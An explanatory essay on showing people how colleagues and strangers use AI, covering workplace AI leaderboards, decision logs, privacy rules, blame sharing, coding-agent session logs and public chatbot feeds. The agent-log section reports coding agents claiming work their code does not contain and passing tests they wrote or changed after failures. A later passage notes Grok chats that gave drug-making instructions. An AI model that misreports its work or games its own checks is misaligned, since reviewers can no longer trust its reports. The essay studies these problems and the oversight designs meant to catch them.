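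Amazon closed its AI leaderboard after employees cheated to climb it, according to 404 Media's *Salesforce's internal AI leaderboard has teams competing for little trophies*. A Salesforce employee told the outlet that staff expect AI use to count towards their performance ratings, if it doesn't already. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a Microsoft engineer admits inflating their token use so nobody would think it was too low.

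These leaderboards measure how much people use AI, and a high score is little evidence that they use it well. A company that keeps a record of past cases could easily rank people similarly by how often they accept the AI's recommendations. That would probably lead people to accept more recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were good.

### A record shaped by reputation

Because of these pressures, a record of what people did with the AI can misrepresent what they thought of it. In Almog's follow-up, freelancers rejected the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements when their use of the AI was private and in 44% when it was visible. A newcomer reading a log of 100 visible disagreements would take all 44 rejections as evidence against the AI, although about 8 of them happened only because someone was watching.

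The display can also overstate how much people agree with the AI. If overriding the AI triggers an audit, as it did for Kuro's sellers, or if managers reward heavy use, some people will accept its output even though they privately disagree. A reader who doesn't know whether the pressure to accept or the pressure to override is stronger can't correct for either.

Comments won't necessarily reveal the problem, because a seller who rejected a price to look independent is unlikely to say so, and may sincerely believe whatever reason they give instead. A company could check by keeping a random tenth of decisions off the display, telling employees beforehand which ones, and comparing acceptance rates for hidden and displayed decisions. A large gap would show that visibility was changing decisions. But this works only if employees believe that nobody will look at the hidden decisions, and a company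 that ranks its staff by token use may struggle to persuade them.

### Rules on monitoring

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that an employer can link to an identifiable person, even if codes replace the names. The employer needs a legal basis and a stated purpose. If it collects comments to help sellers set prices, it can't freely reuse them to rank the sellers. Consent is usually a weak basis, because employees can rarely refuse without fear of the consequences. In Germany, if employees have a works council to represent them, the council has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

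The EU's AI Act treats AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, which brings extra duties. A plain log of human decisions isn't an AI system, but software that scored employees from the log might be. The United States has no comparable general federal law. New York State requires employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use, but this does little to limit how employers use the information.

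Almog's follow-up gives some idea of how many people would object if they could. For the freelancers whose AI use was visible, Almog planned to state in their public feedback whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. The university's ethics committee worried that this could harm the freelancers, so they were given a say. About 30% asked for the information to be left out, and Almog then dropped it for all of them. The freelancers depended on public ratings for future work, so employees might mind less about a display inside their own company. Still, an employer who switches the display on without asking should expect a sizeable minority to dislike it.

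### When sharing the blame is fair

The analyst who warned about surveillance also expected the record to protect people, because a colleague's similar decision "distributes the risk".

That is fair when the colleague's decision shows what a careful person would have done. Atlas's owner fired an analyst for following one bad recommendation. If five experienced colleagues had checked similar recommendations and accepted them, the mistake would look more like a failure of the tool or the company's policy. It would be unjust to punish only the analyst, particularly if the company had told everyone to use the tool.

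Sharing the blame with colleagues stops being fair when they hadn't checked the AI's recommendation either. One analyst may follow a colleague's decision, which followed an earlier one by someone who had simply followed the AI. Each of them can then blame someone else, and the company can blame the vendor. Saying that the display "distributes" blame is therefore slightly misleading, because sharing the blame doesn't reduce the chance of an attack on the client's network and may increase it.

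Sharing blame for errors can make an analyst less likely to check an AI's recommendations. Suppose checking a recommendation takes 1 unit of effort and catches any error, the AI is wrong 8% of the time, and taking the full blame for an error is as bad for the analyst as 50 units of effort. Skipping the check has an expected penalty of 4 units, so a self-interested analyst will check. If five people share the blame equally, each person's expected penalty falls to 0.8, and checking is no longer worth the effort. Very heavy blame also has a drawback, because real checks miss some errors, and an analyst who could lose their job over one may prefer not to use the tool at all.

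An AI's recommendation can help protect a decision-maker from blame even without colleagues' decisions to cite. Almog cites work by Alex Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations protect judges' reputations when the judges make visible mistakes. A record of past cases could add to this protection, since a judge could then point to both the algorithm and other judges who had followed it.

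Contributors can also end up with responsibility they never asked for. In the mock-up, Jess, the director, gave one client a below-cost discount and left a comment about it. If ten junior sellers copy the discount and cite Jess's comment, a manager may ask Jess to answer for all eleven sales. Jess might reasonably write less next time.

A company could protect people and still make sure that someone fixes each error by judging the analyst on what they knew and checked at the time, and making one named person responsible for correcting the tool, the policy or the misleading entry. The analyst would get credit for "I looked at the traffic on this port" but not for "others accepted this".

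### Who does the writing and who benefits

Even a contributor with nothing to fear may not bother to write comments. Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups fails, argued in 1988 that it often requires some people to do extra work for the benefit of others. A display of colleagues' decisions requires such work for every comment. If a seller spends two minutes on a comment that saves ten colleagues a minute each, the team gains eight minutes overall, but the seller loses two.

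A designer who worked with oncologists told Ehsan and colleagues that getting them to give feedback to a system was "a really hard sell". The doctors had very little time and felt that the system should be doing this work for them. The designer said "they're giving you work for free", but the system could break if they didn't take part.

The imbalance is worst for experts, who write the most useful comments and have the least need to read other people's. A seller who reveals how to handle a difficult client may also give up an advantage over colleagues. Some of the data scientists in the 2021 study wanted to train the AI on comments from "top" analysts. That could improve the AI, but Kuro's sellers already suspected the technical staff of trying to automate their jobs, and they might have written less freely if they had thought their comments would train it.

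Kuro's spreadsheet probably succeeded in part because the people who wrote in it also read it, so they benefited within days. The sellers particularly liked being able to give tweet-length reasons. When Ehsan and colleagues tried to document the same tool with a 36-item fact sheet, a developer called it "too much trouble for too little value". Workshop participants also objected to new questionnaires when the company already had suitable documents.

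An employer could count useful comments as part of the job and allow time for them. Paying for each comment would be riskier, because Amazon employees found ways to inflate their token counts, and comments are even easier to produce. It would be better to tell contributors when their comments have helped someone, which would cost the employer almost nothing and give contributors a reason to write more.

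### Hiding names and limiting access

| Option | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Job title or years of experience instead of a name | The contributor's identity, if the group is large enough | The chance to call the person, and what readers know about that person's judgement |
| Totals instead of individual entries | Individual decisions and comments | The reasons, including any fact about one client |
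| Access for the team only | Contributors, from people who don't know the circumstances | Knowledge held by other teams |
| A short template instead of open text | The contributor's time, and some confidential details | Unusual facts that fit none of the fields |

Removing names protects people less than it seems to. At Kuro's company, a team of about five sellers of different ranks usually served each client, so a label like "senior seller, 12 years" would identify someone as surely as a name. Totals can also identify people. If the count of rejections rises from three to four on a day when only one colleague was working, everyone knows who rejected the recommendation.

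Hiding a name from readers does not hide it from a manager who can see the full log. The freelancers in Almog's follow-up had anonymous profiles, but they still relied less on the AI when their reliance was visible, because the specialist's score could affect whether they got more work. To reduce the pressure to look good, a company would have to keep individual records away from anyone who decides on pay, promotion or dismissal. It would then lose an easy way to find an employee who accepts all of the AI's output without reading it. It could still find some of these employees by auditing a random sample of cases, with a rule that the results lead to training before any discipline.

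Team-only access has a similar weakness, because the manager is often a member of the team. One participant in the 2021 study suggested that each team set its own limits, since "every 'tribe' is different". That is sensible if the team can really refuse. If the manager proposes full visibility in a meeting and asks for objections, few people will raise any.

The biggest loss from anonymity is probably the chance to phone the person who knows the client. A display could keep most of this benefit by hiding the author's name but adding a button that sends them a question. The author could then decide whether to answer and reveal who they are. This would be slower than a phone call, and some questions would go unanswered, but the author could speak frankly to one colleague without leaving a permanent comment for everyone to read.

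## Community ratings, shared prompts and public chats for generative AI

Someone who asks a chatbot for a report or a piece of code rarely leaves as clear a record as a seller who makes one decision about one recommended price. They may reword the request four times, keep two paragraphs of the third answer and write the rest themselves. The answer also depends on the prompt (the user's instruction) and often on attached files or earlier messages, and the same prompt can produce a different answer on the next attempt. The other users shown may be strangers, so the reader can't phone them and doesn't know how high their standards are.

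The four questions still apply, but each has to cover more.

| Question | A recommended price | A chat or code suggestion | An agent that completes a long task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The colleague who decided | The person who wrote the prompt, and their experience with this kind of task | The person who set the task, the agent and its model, anyone who stepped in, and whoever approved the result |
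| What | Accepted or rejected, and the outcome | The prompt, any attached material, the answer, and how much of it the person kept | The steps taken and abandoned, the checks run after the last change, and what people corrected |
| When | The date | The date and the model version | The dates of the task, each correction and the approval, with model and tool versions |
| Why | A comment | What the person wanted, and why they kept, changed or dropped the answer | People's reasons, kept apart from the agent's own account of its work |

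The "what" changes most with generative AI. Sellers who see a price of $100 are all judging the same thing, but programmers who ask for the same function often get different code. A vote on one programmer's code helps the next programmer only if the code they get is similar.

### Ratings inside an early code assistant

In 2022, GitHub Copilot mostly suggested code at the programmer's cursor, and the programmer could accept, edit or ignore it. For *It would work for me too* (2022), Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers that summer about how they decided whether to trust such tools. The developers relied partly on online communities, where other people described their experiences with the tools. Developers who read these accounts may infer that a tool would work for them too, but this inference is reliable only to the extent that their tasks are similar to those described.

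The researchers then held 11 sessions in which developers reacted to designs for adding community features to the tool. Some designs showed other users' votes, usage statistics and job titles beside a suggestion, along with links to outside communities. Others gave people a space to share videos of their work with the AI. Participants could see how these features might help them judge a suggestion, but they worried about relevance, distraction, privacy and confidentiality.

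The worry about relevance seems most serious for votes and statistics, since approval from a thousand hobbyists is weak evidence about code for a bank. A video makes relevance easier to judge because it can show the prompt, the failed attempts and the kind of project. But it takes minutes to watch, while a programmer spends seconds on most suggestions, and it may expose an employer's code. Participants in the sessions gave opinions about designs, so the results can't show whether any of the features would have helped developers catch bad code.

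*Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly drew on the same interviews as the earlier paper, since the number of developers, the months and the four researchers all match. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence of what developers want. The later paper adds a different set of designs, which the researchers showed to 12 other developers. These included controls over the AI's suggestions, indicators of the model's confidence, and a dashboard of the user's own history, such as how often they accepted suggestions in each file.

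A personal dashboard leaves out irrelevant data from strangers, but it can also confirm a user's mistaken belief. One interviewee found Copilot's multi-line suggestions unhelpful and decided to stop reading them. This person's acceptance rate for such suggestions would then stay close to zero even if the suggestions improved. Other people's figures could reveal the improvement, which is a reasonable argument for including them. One participant also raised a familiar fear, that employers would use the figures to evaluate staff, even though the dashboard showed users only their own data.

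### What an agent's log can record

These designs assumed that a person would look at each suggestion. In 2026, many developers hand whole tasks to agents, which read and edit files, run commands and test the result before reporting back. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote virtually all of the code that developers committed (saved to the project's history). In another 25%, people wrote all of it and used the agent for other help, such as explaining existing code.

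Developers used to share their use of AI by pasting links to ChatGPT conversations into GitHub, a site where teams store and discuss code. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) reports that they often described the context of the link. A link wasn't necessarily an endorsement. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) examined 1,152 conversations linked to 1,012 reported issues and found that developers had used ChatGPT's code to resolve only about 13% of the issues.

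Newer tools can save the whole session automatically. In *Hello Entire World*, which announced the launch of the company Entire, Dohmke (2026) complained that Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, preserves "what changed, but nothing about why". Entire's tool attaches the prompts, the transcript and a list of the agent's actions to each commit. The sessions Baumann and colleagues collected came from developers who had switched this tool on and published the logs.

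Such logs partly solve the problem of getting people to write down their reasons. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. One user, for example, pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used. People type these corrections to get better work from the agent, so colleagues can later read the reasons in the log without the writer doing any extra work. But the writer was addressing only the agent and may have been careless about what they typed. Before releasing the data, Baumann and colleagues had to use software to remove names, email addresses and secret keys that give access to other systems.

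The log can also measure acceptance as the share of the agent's code that ends up in a commit, which was 59% overall. The share was higher when the agent wrote virtually all the code (65%) than when people and agents both contributed (56%). But an automatic scanner found that commits of the first kind introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, against 0.15 for the second. The two kinds of project may differ, and a scanner misses some weaknesses and raises false alarms. Even so, a display that ranked ways of working by how much code people kept could easily recommend the less safe one. Baumann and colleagues warn that people may keep more code because they check it less.

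An agent's log also contains the agent's own account of its reasons, and presenting this like a colleague's comment would be a mistake. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to see the agent's claims separately from its tools' records. They cite research on 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by agents, in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a claim of work that the code did not contain. Even a true statement that "all tests passed" is weak evidence if the agent wrote the tests itself or changed them after a failure. Estes and colleagues therefore propose a short summary that links each item to a step in the log and identifies who wrote each check.

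They compared what reviewers want to know with what a log can contain. A log shows which agent and model did the work and what task they had. It only partly shows why a change was made and whether it works, because a reviewer still has to interpret the evidence. It doesn't help reviewers find someone with the specialised expertise to judge the change. Interview participants saw finding such people as one of the main uses of the names in the 2021 display, so a company that replaced colleagues' entries with agents' logs would lose that way of finding experts.

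Most pull requests written by agents get no review, according to research that Estes and colleagues cite, and other agents carry out many of the reviews that do happen. If such a change is merged, its "who" entry should be "merged without human review", and the display should not count it as accepted by a person. When a person does comment, a useful entry would show the comment beside what the agent did next. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) pairs the two, using public records of Copilot's work on real projects.

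Nobody has yet shown that these records improve oversight. To test this, Estes and colleagues plan to give one group of reviewers only the code changes, another the raw log, and a third their summary. They plan mainly to measure how often each group approves incorrect changes.

### A fifth question, and another meaning of "social"

Users of a general chatbot, unlike users of a pricing tool, may disagree about what kind of thing they are consulting. In *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) propose adding a fifth question, "which", to the original four. The question is which social roles and personas are justified for a language model in a particular setting, and which ones its users give it. A role is the behaviour people expect of the model, such as that of a tutor. A persona is the character it presents, such as a polite or caring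 one.

Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a person with depression who treats an application as a "digital psychiatrist", although its designers meant it only to offer therapeutic support. After a few good conversations, the person also comes to see it as caring, and may then follow its advice as they would a psychiatrist's. They argue that language models can't be experts because the models only complete text without understanding it. That is debatable, but their proposal doesn't depend on it. The application can't prescribe medicine and isn't bound by a psychiatrist's code of conduct, so the user is mistaken about its role however capable the model is.

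Ferrario and colleagues suggest that the organisation offering the application could publish a list of appropriate and inappropriate roles, with examples. Software could also look for signs of a mistaken role during a conversation and warn the user when the risk passes a threshold. They leave both ideas for future work and suggest comparing the warnings with a fixed disclaimer.

The fifth question doesn't fit well with the other four, which are about what other people did with an AI. Its answers would be most useful to designers, who might learn that thousands of people use their study aid as a therapist. Showing users the same figure could do harm by reassuring them that this use is normal. If designers show users any roles, they should probably show the justified ones rather than the popular ones.

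Research on robots uses "social" in another sense. *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes a mobile robot that explains itself as it moves among people. "Social" here means moving in a way that people find acceptable, for example without interrupting a conversation. The robot photographs the scene, and a language model turns a caption of the photograph into a spoken sentence. The paper doesn't use the term "social transparency", and the robot gives no information about how other people used or judged it.

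This is closer to a model explanation, though a doubtful one. The researchers instructed the language model to finish with "a random suitable rerouting phrase", so the robot could announce a route it hadn't chosen. Even so, 22 of the 30 participants said the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions.

### Public chats that people thought were private

Some companies have shown the general public how other people use AI. Meta released its AI app in late April 2025 with a "Discover" feed, which it called "a place to share and explore how others are using AI" (The Week, 2025). The feed's purpose was similar to that of the sharing spaces in the 2022 study. Newcomers could scroll through real conversations and get ideas for what to ask.

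By June, the feed also contained conversations that people apparently had not meant to publish. 404 Media found embarrassing personal details alongside requests for pictures of dogs as lifeguards. Some chats included home addresses and information about court cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). Meta said that chats stayed private unless the user chose to share them, as DIGIT reports, but some users seem to have thought that the "Share" button saved a chat privately (Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing*, 2025). The Mozilla Foundation (2025), whose petition to Meta gathered more than 10,000 signatures, blamed the lack of clear icons, familiar cues and obstacles that would make people stop before publishing.

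OpenAI asked users more explicitly, but its sharing option still raised privacy concerns. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box labelled "make this chat discoverable". Smaller text explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature*. Google indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI removed the option around the start of August 2025. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, who said that the option was meant "to help people discover useful conversations" but gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Later that month, Fortune also found conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, through Google.

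Ticking a box is poor evidence that a user understood who would be able to read the chat. Removing account names wouldn't have protected people whose chats contained their addresses. A safer design would separate saving a chat, sending it to one person and publishing it to everyone, and would show the user the public page before it went live. A company that only wants to teach newcomers could also invite volunteers to write example chats. These would be less candid than real ones, but beginners could still get ideas from them without seeing strangers' medical histories.

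### What striking results can teach

People tend to post results that are impressive, funny or alarming. A post can therefore show that an AI can do something or fail in a certain way, but not how often either happens. Suppose one image generator produces a striking picture on 2% of attempts and another on 20%. If 100,000 people try each generator once and post only the striking pictures, the first generator's feed has 2,000 posts and the second's has 20,000. Someone who scrolls through 50 posts sees 50 striking pictures in either feed, and likes from early viewers may determine which 50.

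Failures can be more useful to see than successes, because one example is enough to show a user what to check. One of the Grok chats that Fortune reviewed contained instructions for making an illegal drug, and another contained a detailed plan for assassinating Musk. Both violated xAI's terms of service. A feed of conversations chosen to promote Grok would be unlikely to include them. The two chats reveal a serious weakness in Grok's safeguards, but they do not show how common such answers were.

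A shared prompt is better evidence than a shared result because the reader can run it again. If ten attempts produce four usable answers, the method used earlier for sales gives an estimated success rate of 5/12, or 42%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 17% and 69%. This estimate is imprecise, but it corrects a misleading post better than another hundred posts would. To rerun the prompt, the reader needs the same model version, settings and attached files, which a feed may not show. One research question listed in *DevGPT* (2023), a collection of developers' shared conversations, is whether old prompts would still give the same results.

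Automatic logs avoid some of this selection because they include dull sessions too. They still miss sessions that people abandon without committing anything, and Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could inflate the average success score. A language model rated the success of each logged session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If the missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a 0, the true average would be 0.9 × 73.2, or 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

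The figures also depend on who shares and when. Between the April and September 2026 releases of the data, the number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and the share of agents' code that reached a commit rose from 44% to 59%. The share may have risen partly because agents improved and partly because the data covered different projects and agents.

The companies that run public feeds could correct much of the false impression, because they store the failed attempts as well as the posted ones. A newcomer would learn more about the AI's reliability from a label such as "the author's 37th attempt" under a striking picture than from the picture itself.
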